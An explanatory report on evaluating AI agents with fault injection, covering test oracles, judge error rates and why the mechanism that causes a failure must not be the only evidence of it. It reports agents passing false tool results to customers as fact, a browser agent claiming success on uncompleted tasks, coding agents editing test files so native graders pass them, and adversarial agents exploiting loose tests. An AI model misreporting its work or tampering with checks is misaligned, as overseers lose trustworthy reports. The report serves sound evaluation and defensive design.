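# Keeping the judge independent of the mechanism that causes a failure in AI evaluation

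## The parts of a test that provokes a failure

Evaluators of AI systems often provoke the failure they want to study, because a failure that occurs once in ten thousand ordinary runs is hard to study by waiting for it. They feed the system a false result from one of its tools, leave a shortcut in the files it will work on, instruct it to lie, or search for inputs that make it misbehave. After each run, a person or program must decide whether the failure took place. This step is a weak point, because the evidence that is easiest to get is often the log of whatever the evaluator used to cause the failure.

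Suppose a customer asks an airline's customer-service agent, a language model that acts by calling software tools, to change a booking. The agent calls the update tool with the new flight, but the evaluator has rigged the tool so that the update never reaches the database. The tool still returns "status: success", and the agent tells the customer that the change has gone through. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) adapted this case from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. It is one of four kinds of error that they introduced into the work of five agent configurations. Deliberately introducing an error to see how a system responds is called *fault injection*.

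Software testers distinguish faults from failures. *Testing Terminology*, a page of course notes from Simon Fraser University, defines a fault as a flaw that may cause failures, and a failure as an unacceptable departure from required behaviour that is observed during execution. In the booking case, the fault is the missing update, and the failure under study is the false assurance to the customer. A run can contain the fault without the failure, since the agent might look up the reservation, find the old flight still there and tell the customer.

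### What each part has access to, and what it can change

The *inducing mechanism* is the part of an evaluation used to cause the failure. In the booking case it is a fault injector, a piece of code that intercepts the tool call. In other evaluations it is a planted file, a prompt, a fine-tuning run (further training on chosen examples) or an automated search for attacks. The injector identifies the request by its reservation, flight changes, cabin and payment method, then blocks the update but lets the usual acknowledgement through. Its log can therefore record both the true state of the reservation and the false acknowledgement. It has exact information about that moment of the run but none about the agent's later behaviour. It changes only the effect of the update and leaves the lookup tool alone, so a later lookup returns the unchanged reservation.

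The *system under test* is the model or agent being evaluated. He and colleagues call the information available to it the *model-visible history*: the messages, the tool calls and their results. This history excludes the injector's log and anything in the database that a tool call hasn't returned. The agent can change the reservation through its tools and say anything to the customer. It also chooses its next tool call, which affects what evidence it sees. He and colleagues illustrate this with two runs that have the same injected fault. In one, the agent announces the change before looking up the reservation. In the other, it looks up the reservation first and the lookup returns the old flight, but the agent still announces the change.

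Both runs count as *adoption*, meaning the agent treats the injected false value as fact in a later message or action. The definition in *SSCBench* covers messages, tool calls and handoffs to another party, including those that use values the agent derives from the false one. An agent that uses a doubtful value only to verify it, for example by looking up the reservation to see whether the change is there, has not yet adopted it.

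The *record* kept after a run doesn't affect the run, but it limits every verdict that anyone can reach later. If the evaluator keeps only the agent's final message, the record contains the assurance to the customer but no sign of whether it was true. If the evaluator keeps only the injector's log, the record can show whether the assurance was true but not that the agent gave it. He et al. keep the whole model-visible history in order, pair each tool result with the call that produced it, and store the hidden database state separately. The separation matters because hidden state can establish that the injection worked, but not what the agent had seen. Similarly, if the agent writes "I have checked your reservation," the evidence that it checked would be a lookup call in the record, not the sentence itself.

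The *judge* decides whether the failure occurred in a run. It may be a program, a model or a person, and it works from the part of the record that the evaluator provides. Some automated judges in the *SSCBench* study received the numbered transcript, the tool descriptions and the policy that the agent was supposed to follow; others also received a description of the injected fault and of what would contradict it. A judge that is applied after the run can change only the score. This report calls a method of spotting failures a *detector* when the method itself is being measured or when a benchmark uses it as its judge.

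*Ground truth* is the label that evaluators treat as correct when they score a system or a detector. The booking case needs two such labels. Evaluators can check the database to see whether the reservation changed, but they have to interpret what the agent wrote and did to decide whether it adopted the false acknowledgement. For this second label, He and colleagues had three people label 120 runs independently, and a fourth settled every disagreement, even where two of the three agreed. People who write such labels have only the access that the evaluator gives them, and they can be wrong.

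### The test oracle and the oracle problem

Software engineers call the source of the expected result, against which a tester compares a program's actual behaviour, the *test oracle*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The testing blog DevelopSense quotes a 1981 description by Howden in which the oracle is an "external mechanism" for checking output, such as a table, a set of hand-calculated values, the result of a simulation or an informal description of the design. Howden does not argue for the word "external" in that passage.

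The survey more exactly defines a test as a sequence of stimuli and observations, and an oracle as a partial function from such sequences to true or false. Stimuli include both explicit inputs and conditions in the environment, such as the contents of a database. The customer's request is an explicit input, the suppressed update is a stimulus from the environment, and the agent's assurance is an observation. "Partial" means that the oracle may have no verdict for some sequences. Judges of agents need this option because transcripts can be ambiguous. He and colleagues therefore mark some runs as undecidable, where a cruder scheme would have recorded them as free of failure.

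The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Barr and colleagues describe it as the bottleneck of automated testing, because decades of work have produced good ways to generate inputs but no answers to check the outputs against. Elaine Weyuker described the extreme case, which she called non-testable programs. People write these to find out an answer, so they have no correct answer to compare with the output. She also pointed out that a tester can often recognise a wrong result without knowing the right one. DevelopSense gives the example of a program that returns 4.2 for a cosine, when the cosine of any real number lies between −1 and 1.

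Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that the survey classifies, 317 concern *specified* oracles, which check behaviour against a formal statement of what the system should do. The booking tool has such a statement in its contract, under which "success" means a committed update. A checker could find the discrepancy every time by comparing the acknowledgement with the database, but it would be checking the tool rather than the agent. Judging the agent requires a specification of what it may tell a customer for a given state of the evidence, which is much harder to write.

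Another 245 publications concern *derived* oracles, which take the expected result from documents, earlier versions of the system or other executions. A *reference run*, a run of the same task without the inducing mechanism, provides this kind of expected result. Another 76 concern *implicit* oracles, which rely on signs of trouble that apply to nearly any program, such as a crash. Implicit oracles would not help with the booking, where nothing crashes and every message looks normal. The remaining 56 look for ways to reduce the work of reading results when no automatic oracle is available and a person has to do it.

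Fault injection solves part of the oracle problem. The evaluator inserted the error and has the correct value on file, so they know whether the customer's flight changed. They still need an oracle to judge the agent's conduct.

### The errors a judge can make

Oracles are fallible. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats them as heuristics, which help with a decision but sometimes point to the wrong one. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) gives a formal account of how they go wrong, with programs, specifications, tests and oracles as separate parts of a testing system. Gourlay's older formalism allowed each testing system a single built-in oracle and required only that the oracle pass correct programs, so one that passed every program on every test would have met the requirement.

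Let corr(t, p, s) mean that program p meets specification s on test t, and let o(t, p) mean that oracle o passes p on t. In the terms of Staats and colleagues:

- The oracle is *complete* if corr(t, p, s) ⇒ o(t, p), so that it passes all correct behaviour.
- The oracle is *sound* if o(t, p) ⇒ corr(t, p, s), so that whatever it passes really is correct.

An oracle is incomplete if it expects 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334 in an application where 1.3334 is accurate enough. An oracle that observes only some of a program's outputs is unsound, because it will miss faults that appear in the others. According to the paper, oracles are rarely sound in practice. For agents, the verdict has to apply to a particular run, because the same agent can behave differently on the same test, as the two booking runs show.

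Both errors are easy to make in the booking case. If the judge reads only the agent's last message, it will miss an agent that assured the customer, then looked up the reservation and corrected itself, even though the first assurance was already an adoption. If the judge flags every mention of the new flight, it will wrongly flag an agent that wrote "the change to the new flight did not go through".

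Evaluations of AI systems usually treat a failure as the positive result, so a *false positive* is a reported failure that did not occur, and a *false negative* is a failure that the judge missed. In these terms, a sound oracle has no false negatives, and a complete one has no false positives. The counts below are invented for a judge that checks for adoption in 150 runs.

| Runs | Judge reports adoption | Judge reports none | Total |
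|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fault injected, agent adopted it | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Fault injected, agent did not adopt it | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| No fault injected | 2 | 48 | 50 |

*Recall* is the share of real failures that the judge reports, and *precision* is the share of the judge's reports that are right. In the 100 runs with an injected fault, the judge reports adoption 84 times and is right 54 times, so its precision is 64%. Adoption actually occurs in 60 of those runs, so its recall is 90%. An evaluator who accepted these verdicts without checking them would publish an adoption rate of 84% for an agent whose true rate is 60%.

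The *false positive rate* is the share of cases without the failure in which the judge reports one, and it depends heavily on which cases are included. It is 2 of 50, or 4%, in the runs without a fault, and 30 of 40, or 75%, in the runs where the agent met the fault and did not adopt it. Pooling the two groups gives 36%, which describes neither. He and colleagues rightly report the two rates separately. The fault-free runs are *known-answer controls*, cases whose correct verdict is known before the judge sees them, and they are easy to produce. But a judge can do well on them just by noticing whether a fault is present, without determining whether the agent relied on it.

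Precision also depends on how often the failure occurs, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose only 20 of the 100 faulted runs had ended in adoption. With the same recall and 75% false positive rate, the judge would make 18 correct reports and 60 wrong ones, and precision would fall to 23%. A precision figure from a test that provokes failures in most runs therefore does not apply to a setting where failures are rare.

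### The principle

The component that causes a behaviour should not be the only evidence that the behaviour occurred. Otherwise, the evaluation is open to *circularity*, meaning that the evidence for the failure depends on an assumption, component or selection that the test was supposed to examine.

The injector's log is legitimate and often indispensable evidence, but it should not be the sole evidence of a failure. He and colleagues count a run as *triggered* only if the intervention took effect and the false result reached the agent. Without that information, an evaluator could not tell an agent that resisted the fault from one that never encountered it. An old proposal in software engineering similarly treats the developer's statements as evidence but has someone else check them. Barr and colleagues credit Alan Turing with first seeing the need to separate the tester from the developer.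 Turing suggested that the developer write down assertions about the program and the tester check them. In the booking case, the log can establish that the update never happened and that the agent received "status: success". To establish that the agent passed this on as fact, the evaluator has to look at what the agent told the customer.

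## Why causing a failure does not show that it happened

A fault injector's log records what the evaluator did, but several more things have to happen before the agent fails. A scheduled fault may never take effect, or it may take effect without reaching the agent. If it does reach the agent, the agent may carry on as it would have anyway, or it may change its behaviour in some way other than the failure under study. The log normally ends when the fault is delivered, so evidence that the failure occurred has to come from what the agent did afterwards.

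### Where the chain breaks

Some interventions have no effect. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 275 runs from five multi-agent applications and injected a fault into 250 of them. One fault redirects a call to the wrong tool, which changes nothing if that tool returns an equivalent answer, so they redirected calls to tools that behave differently from the correct one. They also checked every faulty run for the signal its fault should leave. When the signal was missing, they traced the problem to the injector and fixed it.

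Other faults occur where the agent never encounters them, like a planted file that it never opens. Ordinary variation can also hide a fault. When Zhang and colleagues delayed a tool's reply by about 15 seconds, the median slowdown was 15.0 seconds. When they put the same delay on a message between agents, the injector still fired, but the results ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower than the clean run because the receiving agent's own working time varied so much.

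An agent can also receive the fault without failing. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) asked five agent configurations for India's current population and replaced the figure in the tool's reply with one from the 2011 census. Three presented the census figure as current. The other two noticed the problem and gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion.

An agent's behaviour can change a lot without the failure occurring. In another scenario, the injector denied an agent permission to write a file. The clean run took three steps. In the faulted run, the agent spent several steps rechecking the directory and reading other files, then reported that it lacked permission. An evaluator looking for invented successes would find none in this run.

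In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), the system under test made the same mistake every time, but the failure followed only some of the time. Xu interrupted the reply after a tool had already changed an external record, so simple agent runtimes (the software that carries out a model's tool calls) sent the request again. In each set of 50 trials, 33 appended an alert or updated a ticket, and the repeated request made a second change in all of them. The other 17 moved a case from one state to the next, and the target rejected the repeated request because the case was no longer in the expected state.

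If a failure can arise only through this chain, its probability is a product:

P(failure | scheduled) = P(effect | scheduled) × P(delivery | effect) × P(change | delivery) × P(failure | change)

With each factor at 95%, about one scheduled intervention in five would end without the failure. A good log can bring the first two factors close to certainty by showing which interventions took effect and arrived, but it doesn't help with the other two. The agent may also fail for unrelated reasons, so evaluators run the task without the intervention as a baseline.

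### What the log does to the probability of failure

Bayes' rule makes the point exact. Let F mean that the failure occurred in a run, and L that the log reports a delivered fault. Then

P(F | L) = P(L | F) P(F) / [P(L | F) P(F) + P(L | not F) P(not F)]

The *likelihood ratio*, P(L | F) / P(L | not F), measures how strongly L supports failure over no failure. Multiplying the prior odds of failure by this ratio gives the odds after seeing L. When a fault was delivered, the log contains the same entry whether or not the agent went on to fail. Both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

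In the invented example of the booking agent, 60 of 100 faulted runs ended in adoption, so someone who knows nothing else about one of those runs should put the probability of adoption at 60%. Reading the log leaves it at 60%, because 0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.6. Even the poor judge in that example, with 90% recall and a 75% false positive rate, is more informative. Its reports of adoption have a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which raises the probability to 64%.

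Even a perfect injector and log would not show which agents failed. If the log misses 2% of delivered faults, and the misses are unrelated to what the agent does later, the ratio is 0.98 / 0.98, which is still 1, the same as with a perfect log.

The ratio does differ from 1 when the evaluator mixes faulted and fault-free runs. Adding the example's 50 fault-free runs, none of which ended in adoption, gives 60 failures in 150 runs, or 40%. All 60 failures have a log entry, as do 40 of the 90 other runs, so the ratio is 2.25 and a log entry raises the probability of failure from 40% to 60%. The entry shows only that the run was faulted. A detailed log may be slightly more informative if it records something that varies with the outcome, such as how late in the task the fault occurred. But to learn that late faults produce more failures, an evaluator would first have to identify the failures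 some other way.

The same answer applies to an intervention that always causes a failure. The log will then match a perfect judge's verdict on every faulted run, but the evaluator knows that the failure rate is 100% only from looking at what the system did.

### The FARM model

Engineers of fault-tolerant computers had separated these quantities decades earlier. Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, proposed injecting physical faults into a prototype to test the mechanisms that were meant to cope with them. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, describe such a test by four sets, whose initials give the FARM model its name:

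- F, the *faults* that the evaluator injects;
- A, the *activations*, meaning the data that exercise the system and so bring the faults into play;
- R, the *readouts*, the observations of how the system behaves;
- M, the *measures*, which the evaluator derives from the other three.

The inputs to a fault-injection test are the faults (F) and the activations that exercise the system (A). The outputs are the readouts of the system's behavior (R) and the measures derived from them (M). The injector's log records the faults, but a failure rate is a measure, and calculating it requires the readouts.

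Arlat and colleagues turn the readouts into yes-or-no statements, such as whether the fault was activated or an error was signalled, and arrange these in a graph. An injected fault becomes an error only if the system's activity triggers it. For example, forcing a pin on a chip to zero has no effect when the pin would have carried a zero anyway. Arlat and colleagues call an experiment without activation "non-significant" and exclude it when estimating how well the system handles errors. From an error, the graph branches according to whether the system detects the error and whether it tolerates it, with failure as a separate end point.

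They applied this to Delta-4, a distributed architecture tested on a network of four computers. In almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, they forced pins to zero or one on the board that connected one computer to the network. In the results they use to illustrate the graph, 93% of the injected faults became errors, as measured by current sensors on the injection devices. In the best-protected version of the system, 4,019 experiments had an activated fault, and the system failed to tolerate the fault in 18 of them. Counting every injected fault as a failure would have overstated the number of failures by a factor of more than 200.

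Readouts can be inconclusive too. Some errors in Delta-4 seemed to be tolerated without being detected. Such an error might still have been dormant when the experiment ended, or an unobserved mechanism might have removed it. Arlat and colleagues note that a more cautious estimate would count these cases as possible failures. They also point out that an expected event that has not occurred by the end of the observation period might occur later or never.

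### How often agents adopted the injected error

In October 2026, He and colleagues published figures showing how often tool-using agents can receive an injected error without failing. Besides the suppressed booking update, *SSCBench* includes three kinds of error that change a tool's output: an earlier return date on a reservation, a different category of payment, and the wrong option for an item in a shop order. They prepared 30 cases of each kind. They ran five configurations, built on two DeepSeek models, two GPT-5.6 models and Claude Sonnet 5, and injected an error into a task only if the configuration had already solved that task without one.

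In 1,189 of the 1,191 faulted runs, the false result reached the agent. As a record of what the evaluators did, the injection log was therefore almost perfect. The agents' behaviour varied much more. These are the results for the first repetition of each case, leaving out runs in which adoption could not be assessed and ten control cases:

| Injected error | Runs | Runs with adoption | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
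| Return date moved earlier | 149 | 149 | 100% |
| Payment category changed | 150 | 89 | 59% |
| Item option swapped | 58 | 47 | 81% |
| Update suppressed, success reported | 141 | 101 | 72% |

A judge that treated every injected error as adopted would be right about every run with an altered return date. It would be wrong about 61 of the 150 runs with an altered payment category, and about 112 of the 498 runs in the table overall. The evaluator could not tell from the log that the rule's accuracy differed so much between the two errors.

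Results varied even more between agents. With suppressed updates, the configuration built on gpt-5.6-luna adopted the false acknowledgement in one run of 29, while the one built on deepseek-v4-pro did so in all 30. When He and colleagues removed an interface cue to read the reservation back and repeated some of these runs, adoption rose from 76 of 115 runs to all 115. An injector's log would record the same suppressed update with or without the cue.

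The adoption figures come from automatic labelling, which agreed with the adjudicated human labels on 111 of 120 runs, so every row of the table has some error. This error is too small to explain the gap between 59% and 100%, but it makes the individual percentages approximate.

### When an agent has had the chance to know better

Evaluators often want to make a stronger claim than adoption, namely that the agent relied on a false value *despite evidence against it*. That claim needs valid *counterevidence*, an observation that refutes the injected value, and the agent must have received it before first using the affected fact. He and colleagues set five conditions for counterevidence:

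- **Authority.** Its source must be at least as authoritative about the fact as the message that carried the error. In the booking case, the stored reservation qualifies.
- **Entity.** It must concern the same thing. Another customer's reservation refutes nothing.
- **Scope.** It must concern the same state or request. A reservation that a later update has changed no longer shows whether the earlier update went through.
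- **Independence.** It must rest on information that the intervention did not alter to agree with the false value.
- **Sufficiency.** Together with what the agent already knows about the task and tools, it must be enough to contradict the error. A product record lists the valid options for a product, but it cannot expose a wrong option in an order until the agent knows which variant the customer ordered.

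Independence matters most here, because without it the other conditions can all appear to hold while the check is worthless. Suppose the injector suppressed the update and also altered the lookup tool to show the new flight. The agent could look up the right reservation at the right time, using its most authoritative source, and would find the false acknowledgement confirmed. He et al. tested a version of this by making the authoritative source agree with the injected value. Agents then adopted that value in all 56 runs with suppressed updates, up from 47, and in all 25 runs with swapped items, up from 22. Agents that had previously avoided the error could no longer do so, and it would be wrong to say that the agents in any of these runs ignored evidence.

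Independence depends on where the information came from, so evidence that refutes an error can arrive in the same message as the error. When the injector moves a return date, it leaves the outbound flight unchanged, so the agent sees a round trip whose dates contradict each other. All 149 of these runs contained valid counterevidence from the start. The agent's own statements never count as counterevidence, however confidently it makes them.

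For the suppressed updates, the stronger claim that an agent disregarded counterevidence depends on when the counterevidence arrived. Of the 101 runs with adoption, 17 received it before the agent first used the false acknowledgement, 27 received it afterwards, and 57 never received it. An evaluator who reported all 101 as cases of agents disregarding the evidence would overstate the number nearly sixfold.

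The adoption rate also depends on which runs are counted. The configuration-level results imply that agents saw the counterevidence before first use in 57 of all 141 runs and adopted the error in 17 of those, or 30%. In the other 84 runs, every agent adopted it. Agents that looked at the reservation first adopted the error much less often, but He and colleagues rightly treat the comparison as descriptive, because the agents chose whether to look. Timing was also linked to whether agents kept the false claim. Of the 17 that adopted it after seeing the counterevidence, 14 still endorsed it at the end of the run. Of the 27 that saw the counterevidence only after adopting the claim, 26 had dropped it by the end.

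### How well automated judges recognised adoption

He and colleagues also tested whether existing automated methods could replace the human labels. Of the 120 labelled runs, 88 contained adoption and 32 did not. They added 40 runs without a fault. The judges could abstain, so the number of runs behind each false positive rate varies. The last row of the table is calculated from the labels and shows the results an evaluator would get by reporting adoption wherever the log recorded a fault.

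| Judge | Recall | Precision | False positives, fault present but not adopted | False positives, no fault |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Check of tool results against their expected format | 0% | none reported | 0/32 | 0/40 |
| Language model with transcript, tool descriptions and policy | 56% | 75% | 15/22 | 3/39 |
| The same, with a description of the fault | 83% | 81% | 16/20 | 5/32 |
| AgentRx, a failure-diagnosis system, adapted to use the fault description | 82% | 82% | 16/30 | 8/39 |
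| Rules about valid states, derived from clean databases | 84% | 72% | 29/32 | 0/40 |
| Injection log alone (calculated) | 100% | 73% | 32/32 | 0/40 |

Researchers often combine precision and recall into a single score, F1, which is their harmonic mean. The best F1 among the judges that covered all 120 runs was 0.82. The injection log alone would score 0.85 without anyone reading the agent's output, because adoption is common in this sample and F1 does not count correct identifications of runs where the agent resisted.

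The rules about valid database states detect the fault, which the evaluator already knew about, rather than whether the agent adopted it. They never raised a false alarm on a clean run, but they flagged 29 of the 32 runs (91%) in which the agent encountered the fault and did not adopt it, compared with 84% of the runs in which it did. The likelihood ratio is about 0.93, so an alarm on a faulted run was, if anything, a slight sign that the agent had not adopted the error.

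Giving the language model a description of the fault raised its recall from 56% to 83%, so information from the injector can improve a judge. However, that judge still raised false alarms in 16 of the 20 non-adopting runs on which it gave a verdict. The adapted AgentRx did better on non-adopting runs, but it found only 9% of adoptions when no counterevidence appeared in the run, compared with at least 90% when some did. An evaluator using it would therefore undercount adoption among agents that never check anything.

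Judges also struggled to find the step where the agent first relied on the false value, which is necessary for any claim about timing. The adapted AgentRx identified the exact step in 51% of the adopting runs. The database rules came within one step about as often but never identified the exact step.

Mazumder and Lia met a similar problem with the judge in AgentCheck, a tool for replaying an agent's task with one altered tool response. Injection succeeded in all 120 of their scenarios, and every agent engaged with the fault. Under fixed pass-or-fail rules, the strongest agent still passed 105 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. A language-model judge also labelled whether each agent had propagated the fault, and reported propagation in 55% of runs for both agents. Because this label "may over-fire", they present its rate as an upper bound and rely on the fixed rules for the main verdict.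 They describe both the label and the rules as fallible signals rather than ground truth.

"Upper bound" is slightly too strong a term, because a judge that raises false alarms can also miss real cases, and its rate is too high only if the false alarms outnumber the misses. The rules and the judge also measure somewhat different things, so not all of the gap between them is error. Still, a measure that gives the same figure for the best and worst agents is of little use for comparing them. The judge's instructions for detecting failures begin by stating that a tool returned a faulty result. Since this is true of every faulted run, it cannot help the judge tell those runs apart, and it might bias the judge toward reporting a failure.

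### Ground truth by construction

A natural objection is that planted faults spare evaluators this trouble. Someone who alters step 12 of a run knows that step 12 is wrong, with more certainty than any human annotator reading an ordinary failure can have. Labelled natural failures are also scarce. *CatchBench* (2026) explains that it plants faults because labelled real failures of the kind it studies do not exist at scale.

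The objection is correct about the input, but its best-known versions for agents don't infer the outcome from the injection. *AgenTracer* (2025) introduces an error into a run that had succeeded and describes the decisive error as "known by construction". *Aegis* (2025) uses the same phrase for its labels. In both, the injection establishes where the error is, but an altered run is kept only if a check of the outcome shows that the system failed.

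Concluding that the injected error caused the failure requires a further inference, because the system might have failed for some other reason. Both benchmarks start from runs that succeeded without the error, and *Aegis* also fixes the random seed and turns off sampling randomness in the model. These precautions make the inference reasonable, but the injector did not record that the error caused the failure.

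Researchers who diagnose faults in cloud software check the label for an injected fault against what the system shows. The benchmark in *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) excludes a case when neither a judge model nor an automatic check can find evidence of the injected fault in the monitoring data. In *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026), three engineers examine each case independently and a senior engineer settles disagreements. The labels are meant to reflect what an expert should observe, "not what the injection command did". *CatchBench* has a similar requirement, that human annotators confirm the injected step is a real fault, but lists it as not met.

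Another risk of labels by construction is that the injection leaves marks of its own. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined benchmarks in which a judge must identify the step that caused a failure. In 311 runs of a text-game agent, the procedure that injected the error also stopped the agent's written reasoning from appearing in later steps. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning, without reading it, found the step labelled faulty 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, which read the runs, found it 58.8% of the time.

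Xu and Gao then trained small models on these labels. The models scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when task-related reasoning was added after the error. Untrained judges lost at most 9 points after the same change. Although the labels were accurate, the trained models had learned to find the injector's traces instead of the agent's mistake.

In a second benchmark, which mixes injected and natural failures, a simple classifier that saw only the words of the current turn located 66% of the injected errors and 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 located 48% of the injected errors and 55% of the natural ones. The natural failures came mostly from different kinds of task than the injected ones, so whether a failure was injected may not explain the whole gap. But an evaluator who tested only on injected errors would have preferred the simple classifier and greatly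 overestimated how well it locates natural failures.

### What the injection record is needed for

The injection record shows in which runs the injection triggered and when the agent received the false value, so evaluators know where to start looking for the agent's first use of that value. It also preserves the original value, which evaluators need to decide what would contradict the error. Zhang and colleagues keep their record in a separate file that lists each fault's type and location, and they remove every trace of the record from what a diagnosis method receives.

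In Xu's experiments, 500 of the original observations on each of two platforms concerned replies that the test harness was supposed to lose or delay after the tool had acted. The harness kept no receipts showing whether it had lost or delayed each reply. A separate store at the target recorded how many times each action had taken effect, so Xu had evidence about the outcomes but could not verify the fault that was supposed to explain them. Xu therefore classified all of these observations as unknown.

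Xu then wrote a new plan, added receipts to the harness and ran the 500 trials again on each platform, leaving the runtime under test unchanged. On Linux, the receipts confirmed the fault in every trial. On Windows, one trial timed out before its first request and stayed in the results as missing. Now that the fault was established, the outcomes could be interpreted. Each of the simpler configurations repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, and the full configuration never repeated it. But the harness writes its receipts while it is handling the fault, and Xu warns that this may affect the run's timing.

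## What makes a checker separate

An injector's log cannot show whether the agent failed, so evaluators usually add a checker that examines what the agent did. They often call this checker separate or independent, but a checker can be separate in one respect and not in another. It might run on a different machine and still read a file that the agent wrote. It might read trustworthy evidence, but with a note attached that describes the injected fault. It might avoid both problems and still make the same mistakes as the system it is judging. Each kind of separation has its own test:

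- *Separate code and state.* Can the system under test or the inducing mechanism change what the judge reads?
- *Separate information.* Does the judge know which condition the run was in, and does it see enough to decide?
- *Separate errors.* Does the judge fail on the same cases as the component it is supposed to check?

### Separate code and state

An evaluator can test whether the judge's code and state are separate from the failure mechanism's by listing everything the judge reads and every component that could have written each item. In the booking case, an injector that altered the lookup tool's replies would mislead a judge that used the same tool, but not one that queried the database directly. The state can also depend on the judge, because a judge with write access can alter what it is grading.

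Most often, the item the system writes is its own report of how the task went. One developer compared such reports with the web pages a browser agent left behind in 160 runs, 20 for each combination of two models and four tasks. After the agent stopped, a program checked the page against a success condition that the developer had fixed beforehand and never showed to the agent. The agent claimed success on a task it had not completed in 91 runs, and it never reported a failure. A claim of success therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, which made it as uninformative as the injector's log.

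Agents' reports are sometimes better than this. When the developer ended the login session partway through a task, one of the models reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. The rate of false claims also varied widely by task, from none in 40 login runs to 77 in 80 runs of two other tasks. The developer built and ran the tests alone, so the exact rates are tentative.

Database testers have long kept the component that causes faults apart from the one that looks for errors. Jepsen is a framework for testing distributed systems, such as databases that keep their data on several machines. A program on a control machine sets up the database and starts client processes that read and write data, while a component called the *nemesis* introduces faults. The program records the start and end of every operation in a *history*. According to the Jepsen tutorial *Checking Correctness*, a *checker* verifies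 whether the history conforms to a *model* of the system's abstract behaviour.

The model describes the database, not the nemesis. The checker therefore reports nothing when the database handles a fault correctly, and it counts a wrong answer to a client as an error whether or not a fault was active at the time.

*Elle* (2020) introduces a checker that works from recorded transactions, which are groups of reads and writes that the database should treat as a unit. Suppose transaction A reads an empty list x and appends an item to list y, while transaction B reads an empty list y and appends an item to list x. A must have come first because it did not see B's item, but by the same reasoning B must have come first. Neither order fits both observations, so the database did not behave as though it had run the transactions one after the other.

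Elle infers dependencies like these from the history and searches for cycles. When it finds one, it reports the transactions involved so that a person can follow the contradiction by hand. Lists suit this method because a later read shows all the items in order, whereas a register shows only its latest value and so supports fewer inferences. *Elle* calls the checker sound, meaning that the anomalies it reports are real. Staats and colleagues would call this property completeness, because they define soundness by what an oracle passes. Elle cannot detect every kind of anomaly, so a clean result is only tentative evidence for a database's claims.

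Jepsen separates roles more than machines. One program schedules the faults, runs the clients and analyses the history. The database can influence the history only through its replies, but a bug in a client could corrupt the history directly. For example, if a client recorded a timed-out write as failed when it had taken effect, the checker could report an anomaly that never happened.

### SplitBench and the grading of coding agents

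Coding agents have far more influence over their graders than a database does, because grading usually means running code that the agent wrote. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues explain in *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) that moving the scorer elsewhere does not solve this problem by itself. In the evaluation framework Inspect AI, scorers run outside the agent's sandbox but typically run the agent's code inside it. The harness for SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, uses a fresh container but takes its verdict from a test log that the agent's code can write to.

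Their own framework, SplitBench, separates running the tests from judging the results. One of its tasks asks the agent to extend a small scripting language so that `"abcdef"[::2]`, which selects every second letter, returns "ace". Grading then works as follows:

1. The agent works in its own environment and stops. SplitBench copies the files that the agent changed in the directories meant for its work, and leaves everything else behind.
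2. SplitBench adds these files to a fresh copy of the original task environment.
3. A trusted component called the *Oracle* releases the test inputs, such as `"abcdef"[::2]`, without the expected results.
4. A small program called an *adapter* runs the agent's code on the inputs and returns the outputs without checking them.
5. SplitBench checks the format and size of the outputs. The Oracle then compares them with the expected answers, which have never left the trusted side.

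SplitBench treats everything in the environment that runs the code, including the adapter, as under the agent's control. A false report that the new feature's tests passed has no effect, because the Oracle compares values and ignores such reports. Each test, or group of tests that the benchmark runs together, gets a fresh environment without network access, so nothing left over from one can affect the next. A crash or a malformed output counts as a failure. SplitBench also stores the evidence behind every verdict, and since the Oracle is deterministic, an evaluator can recompute the verdict later.

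Some tasks need only the comparison. When the agent has to write its answer to a file, the Oracle reads the file within a size limit and never runs the agent's code.

Houlamy and colleagues had AI coding agents convert two existing benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, to this design. The agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks. Most of the others either required something besides a set of files, such as a running service, or set a speed target. The researchers then graded the same work with SplitBench and with the benchmarks' native graders. The two grading methods agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%) on 175 tasks.

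The 18 disagreements mostly favour SplitBench. In five, the tests crashed and the native grader counted them as passed. In 12, the agent had changed the test files or added tests that did not compile, and the native grader ran the files as the agent left them. The last involved code whose result depended on timing. The agreement figure leaves out seven comparisons in which SplitBench wrongly rejected the agent's files because of an error in two of the conversions.

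Separation is also incomplete in 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks. These tasks still use the benchmark's own test runner to get the results of regression tests, which check that existing features work. The agent's code could forge those results, but it could not pass a task by forgery alone, because the Oracle checks the new feature by value.

Agreement with the native graders shows that the conversions preserved the original grading, but the original grading can be wrong. Houlamy and colleagues asked adversarial agents to pass the converted tasks without solving them. None succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench, but agents that could read the grading code but not the expected answers passed in 42 of 168 completed attempts, mainly because the original tests were too loose. Including attempts with less access, 47 passes exploited loose tests, and the native graders also accepted 40 of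 them. SplitBench shares very little state with the native graders, but it makes many of the same mistakes because it inherited their expectations.

### Separate information

A judge that knows which condition a run belongs to can report a difference between conditions where none exists. Suppose an injected fault has no effect on an agent, and in both faulted and clean runs, 20% of transcripts are ambiguous about whether the agent failed and the rest clearly show no failure. If the judge counts ambiguous transcripts as failures when it knows about a fault, and as successes otherwise, it will report failures in 20% of the faulted runs and none of the clean ones. The evaluator would conclude that the fault causes these failures, when the whole difference came from the judge's expectations.

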